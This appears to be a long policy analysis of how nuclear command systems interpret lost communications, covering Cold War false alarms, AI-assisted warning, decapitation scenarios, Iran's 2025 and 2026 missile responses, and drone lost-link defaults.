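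No comparable Soviet case on land has come to light. Podvig surveyed Soviet and Russian false alarms and recorded none in which missile forces lost contact with their commanders and suspected an attack. But he found almost no documents on Soviet accidents, so there may have been a case that nobody has talked about. In the closest case, a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about thirty command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, and all the others recognized the order as a mistake.

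A lost message probably also contributed to the alarm of January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators, who therefore lacked the information that would have shown the rocket was harmless.

According to Podvig, Soviet officers stayed calm in such episodes because they expected any nuclear war to come after a long crisis, their procedures let them wait for explosions, and they knew their warning equipment was unreliable. SAC in 1961 trusted its equipment more, and its bombers were on the runway within minutes.

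### Alarms for bombs and a bomber over Thule

SAC needed a way to tell a dead line from a destroyed radar station. Before the failure of November 1961, the Air Force had already begun testing the Bomb Alarm System, which it leased from Western Union. Three optical sensors stood within 11 miles of each site, connected by telegraph lines to displays at the command posts. The flash of a nuclear explosion travels much faster than its blast, so a sensor had time to report the flash before the blast destroyed it. The display showed green for a working sensor, yellow for one that had lost contact and red for one that had reported an explosion. When a line went dead, officers could check the display for a red light.

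The system became operational on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at Thule and Clear, according to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command.

SAC's other precaution was to keep a bomber near Thule. From 1961 it had nuclear-armed B-52s in the air every day so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It assigned some of them to watch the radar station. If the station went quiet, SAC could radio the bomber's crew and ask whether the station was still there.

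The bomb alarm malfunctioned in November 1965, when a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States. All the sensors in the area that lost contact should have shown yellow, but circuit errors made two of them, in different cities, show red, the signal for a nuclear explosion. A single electrical fault had led to both the blackout and the false alarms. The civilian Office of Emergency Planning put its command center on full alert, although the military apparently did not.

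The Air Force was also developing a detector that would be harder to trigger falsely. NORAD's history describes a prototype around Washington that combined optical, seismic and electromagnetic sensors at four sites. A wiring fault that imitates a flash is unlikely to produce a false seismic signal as well. However, all four sites were to send their data to one regional center, and a fault there could have corrupted the data from all three types of sensor at once.

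### When one accident produces both signs

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on a B-52 over Greenland. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* says the pilot tried to reach Thule but ordered the crew out when smoke filled the cabin and the electricity failed. Six of the seven men on board survived. The empty aircraft crashed on the sea ice 7½ miles from the base, where the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. The note calls the flight a "routine mission", and the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* adds that the bomber was secretly monitoring the BMEWS radar.

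The bomber was flying around Thule so that its crew could tell SAC whether Thule had come under attack, but it was also carrying four nuclear weapons. The radar station, 12 miles from the air base, kept working, so nobody needed the bomber's report. But a burning aircraft with no pilot could have come down almost anywhere, including on the station.

| What SAC would have seen | Obvious explanation | Another cause that fits |
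|---|---|---|
| Radar link dead, bomb alarm yellow, bomber reports the station intact | A broken line | A fault inside the station |
| Radar link dead, bomb alarm yellow, bomber silent | Sabotage or a conventional attack | The bomber has crashed into the station or its cables |
| Radar link dead, bomb alarm red, bomber silent | A nuclear attack on Thule | The bomber has crashed there and one of its bombs has exploded |

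The Defense Department said at the time that the bombs were unarmed and could not have caused a nuclear explosion. That makes the accident in the bottom row very improbable. But a Soviet nuclear attack on Thule on a quiet Sunday in January was also very improbable, and an officer looking at those three signs would have had to compare the two. He might not have thought of the accident at all. An aircraft without bombs could have watched the radar just as well without creating this problem, but SAC had combined the watch with its airborne alert. The United States ended the nuclear alert flights soon after the crash.

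On a website about Cold War communications, Wentworth repeats a late friend's story that the crash did set off a false alarm. The friend, who had worked in Thule's cable building, said that the bomber hit the bomb alarm's cable and triggered a false report of a nuclear explosion, and that SAC believed for some time that a bomb had destroyed the base. The events of 1965 show that a damaged circuit could turn a light red. But the story is second-hand, no document supports it, and parts of it fit the official record badly. In the story, for instance, the aircraft narrowly misses a building on the base, and the seventh man on board is an unauthorized passenger.

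#### What a second sign is worth

Lost contact becomes useful evidence of an attack when a second sign also suggests one, provided that no single accident or trick could cause both. An example with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose an attack comes in 100 out of 100,000 tense weeks and always cuts the link. Faults cut the link in 1% of the weeks without an attack, or about 1,000 weeks. A commander who knows only that the link is silent is therefore under attack in 100 cases out of 1,100, or one in eleven. Suppose the commander also has a bomb alarm that always goes off in an attack and goes off by mistake in one out of a thousand weeks without one. If these mistakes are unrelated to the faults in the link, about one of the 1,000 false silences will come with a false alarm, and a commander who sees both signs can be 99% sure of an attack.

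But suppose that half of the faults that cut the link also trip the alarm, as the 1965 blackout did in two cities. Then 500 false silences come with an alarm, and silence plus an alarm means an attack only one time in six. False alarms now occur in about 600 peaceful weeks instead of 100, which is still less than one week in a hundred. But all the extra false alarms come when the link is down, so engineers can easily miss them if they test the alarm only while the link is working.

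On 23 May 1967, interference from the sun struck both the BMEWS radars and SAC's radio. Officers near Omaha had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the cause was natural or the Soviets were jamming them to hide an attack, according to National Geographic. A researcher interviewed by CBS News described three bursts from the sun. The second degraded the radio links that SAC would use to talk to its aircraft, and the third began to degrade the radars. Officers who treated the two failures as separate clues would have seen what looked like preparation for war.

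They had evidence from outside both systems. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, several observatories were already sending daily reports to NORAD's solar forecasters. That day, observatories in New Mexico and Colorado saw a flare visible to the naked eye, which no Soviet jammer could have produced, and one in Massachusetts measured unprecedented radio emissions.

Missile warning now relies on a similar principle. Satellites look for the heat of a launch, and radars look for the missile in flight. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, explains that this filters out errors that affect only one kind of sensor, but not errors that arise outside the sensors or real events that resemble an attack to both. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in a NORAD computer generated false warnings of incoming missiles, and the crew of the President's emergency command aircraft taxied into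 position for takeoff. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* notes that the alert ended because the warning sensors themselves showed nothing unusual. Officers could find the error because they could check the sensors directly instead of relying on the computer.

A commander can't check an alarm if the sensors go silent. In one of Barrett's scenarios, a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, reports them, and is then struck by orbital debris. The Russian operators are left with an alarm they can't verify and a silence that looks like sabotage. The flares and the debris strike are unrelated, but an officer under stress would probably connect them.

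American planners in the 1960s found some comfort in silence of this kind. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could fool, black out or attack BMEWS, but would lose the advantage of surprise if the United States treated the interference as a sign of attack. This works against an enemy who wants surprise, but anyone who wants to cause an alarm could do so just by interfering with the system.

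### AI as the judge of silence

According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that human analysts miss. Agahi also describes software to reject false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, and proposed systems that would compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles or detect a failing sensor from odd patterns in its readings.

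The historical cases are a good argument for using AI to look for harmless explanations. In 1961 somebody at the telephone company presumably knew, or could have found out, that SAC's lines met at one relay. In 1967 solar forecasters had the explanation. In 1995 Norway's launch notice was probably in some Russian office. A system with access to circuit maps, solar observations, maintenance logs and foreign launch notices could have given the responsible officer the harmless explanation within seconds. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge a threat. That depends a good deal on what information its operators give it, and current systems can absorb far more context than an officer can in ten minutes.

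The shortage of examples is harder to overcome. Horowitz's point that no one has fought a nuclear missile war applies even more strongly to lost contact. Engineers have records of thousands of ordinary outages, so a system can learn to recognize very well those caused by storms, faulty circuit cards and severed cables. But there is no record of a nuclear power losing its command to an attack, and simulations of one can only reflect their designers' guesses.

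A system trained this way should therefore be much better at recognizing harmless silences than real attacks. If it reports that an outage matches the failure of a certain relay, and a technician confirms it, the officer has evidence that the silence is harmless. If it finds no harmless explanation, that is weaker evidence of an attack than he may think, because the fault may be new. The failure of 1961 was new, and so was the one that turned two lights red in 1965. A designer who let "no known fault" count as a gate would repeat SAC's mistake about its wiring.

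An adversary can also manipulate the system's inputs, and its intelligence service will try to study the classifier. An adversary that wants to delay retaliation would make its attack resemble an ordinary breakdown, so that the system recommends waiting. One that wants a false alarm would try to suppress signs that an outage is ordinary. Combining many sources makes both harder, as long as the adversary can't interfere with most of them at once.

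Data fusion can undermine that protection. If satellites, radars, seismometers and telephone records all reach the commander through one AI program, an error or an intruder in that program affects all of them. The program becomes a single point of failure, like the Colorado relay station or the 46-cent chip, but with more persuasive output. In 1980 officers could check the computer's output against the sensors. Today's officers need to keep that ability, with displays that don't pass through the AI and people who still know how to read them.

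Officers may also stop checking AI assessments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions how much control humans really have if decision makers rely on these assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they need AI to keep up. Better performance will probably make this worse. Soviet officers distrusted their warning system because it often failed, and nearly thirty command posts ignored a mistaken order. If a system has been right about every outage for ten years, its operators will trust it and be out of practice at doubting it when it's wrong.

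Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as an example of the danger of relying on unverified AI assessments. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it isn't clear how much AI contributed. The strike is also only loosely comparable to nuclear warning, because planners in a conventional campaign choose among many targets, while a commander facing silence has one decision to make. But the commander will have less time to check an AI assessment.

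The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of its systems that take account of AI. For lost contact, such a review would be most useful if it traced each source of evidence back to its origin and looked for shared power supplies, buildings, software and suppliers. This check would have prevented the alarm of 1961.

#### Cheaper ways to cause silence

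AI also helps people who want to break the link. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic with evidence that governments and other groups have tried to use advanced AI for cyber operations. Scarce experts used to spend a long time searching large amounts of software for weaknesses, and AI reduces the expert time needed. Defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find, but military equipment often stays in service for decades and is slow to change.

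AI helps much less with some parts of an attack. An attacker still needs a way into isolated networks, and still has to move a jammer within range or cut a seabed cable. AI is most likely to affect first the newer, networked parts of command systems and the commercial telephone, power and satellite companies that serve them. Those companies also carry much of the evidence a commander would use to check a silence, so one campaign against them could both cause the silence and remove that evidence.

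If more people can cause silence, each silence is weaker evidence that a government has decided to attack. In the invented example, making false silences ten times as common would reduce the share of silences caused by a real attack from one in eleven to about one in a hundred. The cheaper tools might also tempt a government to try a real decapitation, which would push the share back up. A commander could not measure either change, and a launch default based on the old figures would stay the same.

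## How long can an attacker block an authorized order?

Steinbruner thought a hold default made attacking the command system more tempting than attacking the weapons. Defenders of hold defaults mostly accept that an enemy could break a command link, but they doubt it could keep the link broken long enough to escape retaliation.

How long an attacker must block an order depends on how long the weapons can survive. A half-hour interruption can permanently prevent missiles from launching if enemy warheads will hit their silos within that time, but it only delays retaliation by half an hour if the weapons can survive for weeks. To prevent retaliation altogether, an attacker has to destroy the waiting weapons before an order gets through or make sure that nobody with the authority to send one survives.

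### Keeping orders moving

The best public information is about the United States. According to CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, the American network sends orders over copper and fiber-optic cables, by radio, and through relays on aircraft and satellites. Some radio signals travel in a straight line, some follow the ground, and some bounce off the upper atmosphere. Their frequencies range from very low (VLF) to extremely high, because nuclear explosions and jammers don't affect all frequencies equally. Transmitters hop between channels in a pattern that looks random, so jamming one channel blocks only fragments of the message. A launch order is short enough for even a slow channel to carry.

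Leaders also need a safe place to give orders from. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) describes two main American protections against decapitation. Aircraft can carry the President and other senior leaders away from likely targets and serve as flying command posts. Launch procedures are also quick enough for the President to order a strike before incoming warheads explode. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has its own airborne command post, called Looking Glass. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force kept one of these aircraft in the air at all times. Today's command aircraft normally wait on the ground, so they need some warning to get away.

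Submarines are harder to reach because seawater absorbs ordinary radio. VLF signals penetrate a few meters, enough for a submarine to listen through a long antenna that floats near the surface, without coming up or replying. The shore stations that send these signals are enormous and can't move, so an enemy would probably destroy them early. For this reason, the US Navy also has aircraft that relay the order through a trailing wire antenna several kilometers long. It once had transmitters on even lower frequencies, which reached deeper water, but shut them down in 2004, according to CSIS.

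Until 1991 the United States had command rockets too. The Emergency Rocket Communications System consisted of a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters in place of warheads. A crew would record the launch order, and the rocket would broadcast it from space to bombers, missile crews and other forces over a huge area. Perimeter's rockets could launch other missiles directly, but the American ones only passed an order to human crews. The American rockets needed no runway or satellite already in orbit, and no other American channel has quite replaced that combination.

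If the president dies, authority passes to the vice president, then to the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and then through the cabinet in a fixed order. The list is long, but most of the people on it work in Washington. One successor stays elsewhere when the others gather for events such as the State of the Union address.

Official reviews have found this redundancy less reliable than its design suggests. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) quotes a declassified history in which a Strategic Air Command (SAC) group called American warning and communications systems "fragile" in 1979. Two years later, a Pentagon report found that the country could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack or stay connected to the forces. The system has since improved, but the public summary of a 2015 audit still mentioned known gaps. Separate channels can also share a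 hidden weak point, as SAC's telephone lines did in 1961. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the command systems of newer nuclear states, such as North Korea, to be easier to break into than the American one.

### Weapons that can wait

Missiles in silos can wait indefinitely for a launch order if they are not attacked, but only about half an hour if warheads are already on the way. Bombers in the air can wait until they run short of fuel. An undetected missile submarine can wait for weeks or months, until its food runs out. To stop it from firing, an attacker has to block every channel to it throughout that time, while surviving officials, technicians and aircrews try to restore one.

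An example with invented numbers shows how much it helps to be able to wait. Suppose an attack cuts off a submarine fleet, and in each hour afterward the surviving government has a 10% chance of restoring a channel. The order would still be blocked after six hours in 53% of cases, after a day in 8%, and after three days in only one case in 2,000. A force with the same communications that could survive only six hours would fail to receive the order more than half the time.

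If there is also a 5% chance that the attack has killed or permanently isolated everyone entitled to give the order, the chance of a blocked order never falls below 5%, however long the submarines stay at sea. Waiting helps only when somebody is left to give the order. Better radios wouldn't reduce that 5%, but a wider choice of successors would, as would instructions like those that British captains carry.

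A delay can help the victim, because a government that doesn't have to respond within minutes can find out who attacked and whether the attack is over. But the attacker can use the time too, for example to destroy missiles still in their silos or to offer terms to whoever has inherited power. Retaliation that arrives late may also be smaller.

This favors states with submarines that can hide. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have them, and China has been building up its fleet. A state that relies on land-based missiles and a few known command posts has much less time to restore a broken link. A strict hold default is therefore far more dangerous for such a state than for the United States, whose forces shape most of the published debate.

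### What decapitation from orbit would require

Wright and Fetter's paper, submitted to *Science & Global Security* on 2 November 2026, is the most recent detailed study of whether an attacker could kill the American leadership before it could respond. It examines fractional orbital bombardment, in which a rocket puts a nuclear weapon into orbit and a small booster brings it down before it completes one orbit. The Soviet Union had such a system in service from 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. A Chinese test in 2021 revived interest in the idea.

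With a normal intercontinental missile, about 20 minutes pass between the first alert to the President and the explosion. A weapon on a low orbital path would cut this to about ten. Radar would also confirm the attack later, and American doctrine allows silo-based missiles to launch on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Wright and Fetter still conclude that the United States would have enough time to order a response, so an attacker could not count on preventing one.

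To block an authorized order, the attacker would have to cut the warning time below ten minutes. Wright and Fetter think this might be possible if the United States mistook the weapons for ordinary satellites until they began to descend, which they calculate would leave four to nine minutes. That would probably be too little time to move the President to safety, and perhaps even to tell the President about the attack. A handful of warheads could be enough for such an attack, since there are few key command sites.

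The attack would be hard to carry out. Governments normally announce space launches two or three days ahead, so a hurried launch in a crisis would attract suspicion, and an announced one would be hard to time. In the study's examples, the versions that gave the least warning took the longest, up to half a day from the first launch to the strike. During those hours, the crisis could change or somebody could discover the plan. Warheads returning from orbit would also get hotter than on an ordinary missile path, so a cautious government would want to test them first, and the United States would probably notice the tests.

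Even if the attack worked, most of the American arsenal would survive. Wright and Fetter say an adversary might reasonably believe that killing the President and most potential successors would prevent, reduce or significantly delay retaliation. These outcomes differ greatly for the attacker, because the submarines can still fire after a delay. The adversary also could not know whether a successor was already in a secure place with response options prepared. Wright and Fetter therefore expect a government to consider such an attack only if it believed an American nuclear strike was coming anyway.

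Their main remedy is to convince adversaries that a successor would survive. In a severe crisis, the United States could send someone in the line of succession to a protected site, brief that person on possible responses, and tell adversaries about this practice without revealing the location. This would reduce the 5% in the invented example without adding any risk that a broken link could start a war. It seems a much better answer to short-warning decapitation than a launch default. But it depends on politicians agreeing to leave Washington in time, and an adversary might take the move as a sign that the United States was about to strike.

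Wright and Fetter also worry that countries will respond to the threat by making launch decisions faster. That would protect against a blocked order at the start of an attack, but it would give leaders less time to recognize a false alarm.

### Secret access to an enemy's command system

A cyberattack might block an order without killing anyone. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the access such an attack requires is far more useful for fighting a war than for preventing one. They also argue that it could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous because the victim doesn't know about it.

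Their argument starts from the fact that governments can show off nuclear weapons, which is unusual for a weapon. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. This did little to weaken its position, because an enemy that knows about a nuclear missile still can't do much to stop it. Each side could therefore see roughly how destructive a war would be, which encouraged both to compromise.

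Hacking works the other way, because access to a network depends on flaws that the victim hasn't noticed. An attacker who claims to have such access without giving details seems to be bluffing, but giving details lets the victim repair the flaws. Gartzke and Lindsay's example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

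Suppose two nuclear states, A and B, dispute an island, and A has secretly broken into B's command system. A believes there is only a 5% chance that B could get a launch order through, so it refuses to back down. B believes the chance is 95%, so it also refuses and expects A to back down. A can't correct B's mistake without revealing the break-in and losing its advantage. The two states may end up at war even though each is acting sensibly on what it knows.

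Other writers have mostly worried about a victim that discovers the intrusion and rushes to use its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay find this plausible, but point out that a government that learned how weak its position was might also compromise. They think a victim unaware of the intrusion is more dangerous, because it keeps making threats it may no longer be able to carry out.

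This conflicts with a worst case that Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, takes from the RAND analyst Martin Libicki. In it, a state disables its enemy's nuclear weapons by hacking and then uses its "temporary monopoly of power" to coerce the enemy. On Gartzke and Lindsay's reasoning, the monopoly would start to disappear as soon as the hacker announced it. They make an exception for sabotage that takes longer to repair than the crisis lasts, such as hidden components in hardware that is hard to reach. Libicki's scenario is possible only until the repair is finished, and the hacker would have to guess how long that would take.

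How long a block lasts also matters to an attacker that wants to fight. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss Canopy Wing, an alleged American program known from documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack. They doubt that anyone would have blocked communications without also attacking, because "a blinded adversary would eventually see again" and would hurry to restore its ability to launch, expecting an attack at any moment. The repairs would also make much of the attacker's intelligence useless. The attacker would therefore have only one chance, and a strong reason to combine the block with a massive strike on the adversary's weapons.

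Even a short interruption can therefore be dangerous. An hour's interruption can't protect an attacker from retaliation by submarines, but it can persuade an overconfident government to try to destroy the defender's other forces. A hold default with a well-hidden submarine fleet gives the attacker the least reason to try, provided the attacker understands how long the fleet can wait for orders.

The attacker also cannot be sure of getting the hour. Lindsay stresses in the Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* how hard it is to get into a nuclear command system remotely and control it undetected. Futter thinks the defending government, too, may never be able to know whether its nuclear systems are compromised or will work when it needs them.

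In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people act when they think such access exists. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong rival. Some teams had access to the rival's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither. Fear of their own weakness gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with access to the rival's system became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces, as Gartzke and Lindsay would expect.

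Teams with a weakness often turned to predelegation or automatic launch, and were too sure that this solved the problem. This supports Acton's worry that fear of cyberattack will lead governments to hand launch authority to junior officers. But these teams had been told about their weakness, so the game could not reproduce the situation that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most, in which the victim does not know that anything is wrong.

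### Iran in June 2025

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large missile force and has lost much of its military leadership to attacks twice in under a year. Those attacks are the best recent evidence of how long decapitation can delay a state's response.

Israel attacked Iran in the early hours of 13 June 2025. As the attack became likely, commanders of the Revolutionary Guards' air force met in a bunker to coordinate the response, according to Axios' *How Israeli spies and pilots crippled an Iranian counterstrike*. Israel knew about this emergency procedure and the bunker's location, and killed them there. The opening strikes also killed the heads of the Guards, the armed forces and the emergency military headquarters. Israel had prepared for Iran to retaliate quickly with 300 to 500 ballistic missiles, but at first none came. An Israeli official said there was "nobody to give the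 order".

Two days before the attack, Iran claimed to have a finished plan for an "immediate counterstrike" with hundreds of missiles. Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reported on the day of the attack that Iran launched more than 100 drones about six hours after the first strikes, and that none reached Israeli airspace. The first ballistic missiles came after about 18 hours, in two waves totaling fewer than 100.

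The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, survived and quickly named new heads for the armed forces, the Guards and the emergency headquarters. When the Guards' Aerospace Force launched its missiles, Rezaei and colleagues still could not tell who would take over the force. Either someone had taken charge without an announcement, or the force could by then manage without a permanent chief.

### Iran from 28 February 2026

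The second attack hit the leadership harder. The United States and Israel began it at 8:15 a.m. Israeli time, according to the Alma Center's *Daily Report* (2026). They had waited until senior leaders would be meeting. This time they killed Khamenei, along with the defense minister and the new heads of the Guards and the armed forces. CBS reported that at least 40 leaders were killed, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026).

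Iran still responded much faster. In *Iran responds to USA and Israel with ballistic missile launches*, Massa (2026) puts the first salvo against Israel at 9:10 a.m. Italian time (10:10 in Israel). That is an hour and 55 minutes after the attack began, a figure that combines two sources. Massa may have recorded when the missiles arrived rather than when they were launched, but an error of some minutes is small compared with the 18 hours of 2025.

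The Guards had prepared for losing their leaders by delegating authority far down the ranks before the attack, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A deputy defense minister said every commander had named successors across three ranks, so that someone could take over immediately. Decentralization had been part of the Guards' doctrine for almost 20 years. They adopted it after watching the Iraqi army collapse in 2003, when units that lost contact with their leaders could do very little. Yet in June 2025 the missile commanders had gathered in one bunker, so the missile force, which most needed the doctrine, had apparently not adopted it.

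| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership losses at the start** | Heads of the armed forces, the Guards and the missile force. Khamenei survived. | Khamenei, the defense minister and the heads of the armed forces and the Guards |
| **How Iran had arranged its response** | Senior commanders met to coordinate it | Units had authority and general instructions in advance |
| **First ballistic missiles at Israel** | After about 18 hours | After about two hours |
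| **First day's missile fire at Israel** | Two waves, fewer than 100 missiles | Many small salvos, perhaps 40 to 80 missiles |

Counts of the small salvos differ widely, mostly because sources differ on what makes a separate barrage. The Institute for the Study of War counted 20 barrages at Israel on 28 February and cited a report of two to four missiles in each. The Alma Center counted 23 waves by 5 p.m. Israeli time, but it added up attacks region by region, so it may have counted some salvos twice. Cicurel, Brody and Havdala (2026), in *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, counted 11 waves and about 60 missiles by 6 p.m., and Massa counted nine or ten salvos and about 40 missiles by mid-afternoon. Both missile totals fit the Institute's figures, which imply 40 to 80 missiles.

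On 1 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the country's military units were "independent" and "somewhat isolated", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said they were following general instructions given in advance, not direct orders from the political leadership, and that a drone attack on Oman was "not our choice". Three days later, Iran fired on Turkey, a member of NATO.

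Araghchi had a good reason to disown the attack on Oman, whose foreign minister had mediated the last three rounds of talks between Iran and the United States, but his remark is still consistent with what the Guards said about delegation. The attack on Turkey is harder to interpret. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards, told Reuters that increasingly wild strikes on civilian targets in the Gulf might mean command was breaking down. Reuters added that the strikes might also have been meant to spread the burden of the war.

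### How much did delegation matter?

It would be easy to conclude that delegation cut Iran's response time from 18 hours to two, but several other things had also changed.

Iran's speed in 2026 may have come partly from the order in which its enemies chose their targets. In 2025, Israeli agents inside Iran used smuggled drones to hit missile launchers near Tehran during the opening strike, and aircraft attacked launchers and storage sites through the following day. In 2026 the attackers also struck launchers, but according to the Alma Center, the largest Israeli strike, by about 200 aircraft on missile and air defense sites, came in the afternoon. By then Iran had been firing for hours.

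Destroyed launchers can't explain the whole delay in 2025, though. Iran still had enough launchers to fire two waves after 18 hours, and most of those must have existed in the first hour. Crews may have spent part of the time moving missiles or clearing damaged sites. They may also have been waiting for a coordinated attack, since an Israeli official thought Iran wanted a barrage large enough to overwhelm Israel's defenses. But the men killed in the bunker were responsible for that coordination. The Institute for the Study of War also attributes the delay partly to disrupted command.

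Iran had more warning before the second attack. Azizi and van Veen (2026) write in *America and Israel against Iran* that the first attack surprised Iran, but by the second it had rebuilt its strategy around decentralization, dispersal and guaranteed retaliation. It had watched American forces gather as talks failed, and had moved launchers to its southern coast. Israel still claimed tactical surprise in 2026, and the deaths of so many leaders at once support that claim. Iran seems to have expected a war but not known exactly when it would start.

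Warning does not always help, however. In 2025 Iran's commanders had enough warning to follow their emergency procedure, which put them all in one place. In 2026 preparation helped because Iran had already made the important decisions and spread them among many people. Iran used the months of warning to delegate, so the effects of warning and delegation are hard to separate.

A third possibility is that Iran chose to be slow or restrained in 2025. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran restrained its fire that June to preserve its options and learn about Israeli and American defenses. This reasonably explains the later waves and the limited response to American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. It is less convincing for the first 18 hours, because Iran had just promised an immediate counterstrike and had lost the people who were supposed to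 run it.

The small salvos of 2026 could also have been deliberate. Cicurel and colleagues think Iran spread them through the day to keep Israel and the Gulf states under constant pressure. The Institute for the Study of War sees them as a sign that units were struggling to coordinate, since small salvos are easier to intercept. Both could be true if Tehran told its units in advance to fire a few missiles whenever they could, knowing it might not be able to coordinate larger salvos.

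#### The fall in fire

Iran's fire at Israel fell from at least 20 barrages on the first day to four in the next 24 hours. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the drop to strikes on launchers and storage sites, and possibly on the command network. Anonymous sources told an Iranian opposition outlet that parts of the chain of command were failing to pass on instructions, and that some soldiers had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of being bombed.

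Iran's overall fire may have declined less than its fire at Israel. An Israeli correspondent estimated that Iran fired 170 ballistic missiles at Israel and American bases on the first day. By the end of the second, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain together reported intercepting 307 ballistic missiles and 969 drones. If these figures are roughly right, Iran fired more missiles at the Gulf on the second day than on the first. Shorter-range missiles and drones could reach those countries, so Iran may have been saving or losing its long-range weapons while other units kept firing.

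The decline soon became widespread. Heinrichs found in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* that Iran's launch rates fell by about 90% within the first 100 hours. Delegation helped Iran start launching quickly, but it couldn't protect launchers from aircraft overhead.

Iran was nevertheless still firing five weeks later, and its forces, though built to work in isolation, were apparently never completely cut off. In RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026), the analyst Robert Tollast said local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders, but still needed "command and control infrastructure of some kind". He suggested crews might be using field telephones or messengers, since the enemy would intercept radio and mobile phone calls, and mentioned reports of a military fiber-optic network.

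The government also kept enough control to agree to a ceasefire from 8 April. Azizi and van Veen's account of the next two weeks describes Israeli strikes on Lebanon and a struggle over shipping, but no isolated Iranian units that continued firing missiles. War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* reports that limited exchanges of fire resumed in September. Iran's leaders could evidently call off most of the people they had delegated to, although they had more than five weeks to reach them.

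#### What carries over to nuclear weapons

The Iranian case supports both sides of the argument about hold defaults. In 2025 Iran's centralized force, which had no hidden submarines, recovered from decapitation within 18 hours, which suggests that paralysis is usually temporary. But that would be far too long for nuclear missiles in known silos if enemy warheads were half an hour away. Khamenei was also still alive to appoint new commanders, and nobody knows how long recovery would have taken if he had died in June 2025 with the same arrangements in place.

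The comparison involves conventional weapons and authority delegated to people, not an automatic trigger. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a loss of communications triggered any Iranian missile launch. The crews could see that their country was under attack, so they didn't have to work out what losing contact meant. They also seem to have had everything they needed to fire. Nuclear crews may need codes from above, and a junior officer without the codes can't retaliate by taking the initiative.

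Scattered fire also handicaps conventional missiles more than nuclear ones. Conventional missiles have to arrive in large numbers to get through good defenses and do serious damage, while a single nuclear missile that got through could destroy a city. Isolated nuclear units would therefore be a stronger deterrent to decapitation than Iran's missile crews were, and a much greater danger to any country in Oman's position.

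## What attackers do to drones whose lost-link behavior is known

Iran's missile crews could keep firing after their commanders died because they had instructions for that situation. Military drones carry similar instructions in software. A drone's *lost-link behavior* is what its designers or operators have programmed it to do when it loses contact with the operator. Drones need these instructions even in peacetime, since they can lose contact by flying behind a hill. In war, enemies also cut the link on purpose, and in Ukraine they do it every day.

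Adversaries have rarely attacked nuclear command links, so there is little direct evidence of how they would exploit a nuclear default. There is far more evidence about drones.

### Five lost-link behaviors

Most lost-link rules are versions of five behaviors, and an enemy that cuts the link gets something different from each.

| Behavior | What the enemy gains by cutting the link | What the enemy still risks |
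|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission ends, and the drone may show where its base is. | The drone survives and can come back. |
| Loiter until contact resumes | The drone wastes its fuel or battery. | It resumes the mission if the link recovers in time. |
| Land | The mission ends, and the enemy may capture the drone. | It may come down out of reach. |
| Continue to a target the operator has chosen | The operator can't call off the attack, which seldom helps the people under attack. | The strike goes ahead. |
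| Search for targets alone | The operator can't correct the drone if it chooses a decoy or a bystander. | The drone may find a real target. |

Returning, loitering and landing are hold defaults, and they make jamming attractive because one jammer can stop every drone in range without hitting any of them. Returning and loitering also require the drone to know its position. Many drones rely on satellite navigation, whose signals are weak, so an enemy that has cut the operator's link can often attack the navigation too.

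A drone that continues to a chosen target after losing its link resembles the bombers of the 1950s under "continue unless recalled". The operator has already ordered the attack and loses only the ability to call it off. A drone that searches for targets on its own is closer to a launch default if it starts choosing them because it has lost contact. Jamming then makes the drone more dangerous, though not necessarily to the people the operator wanted to attack.

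An enemy can learn what a drone does when it loses its link without a leaked manual, either by jamming drones repeatedly and watching what happens or by taking apart one that has crashed. Neither method works well against nuclear forces.

### The RQ-170 that landed in Iran

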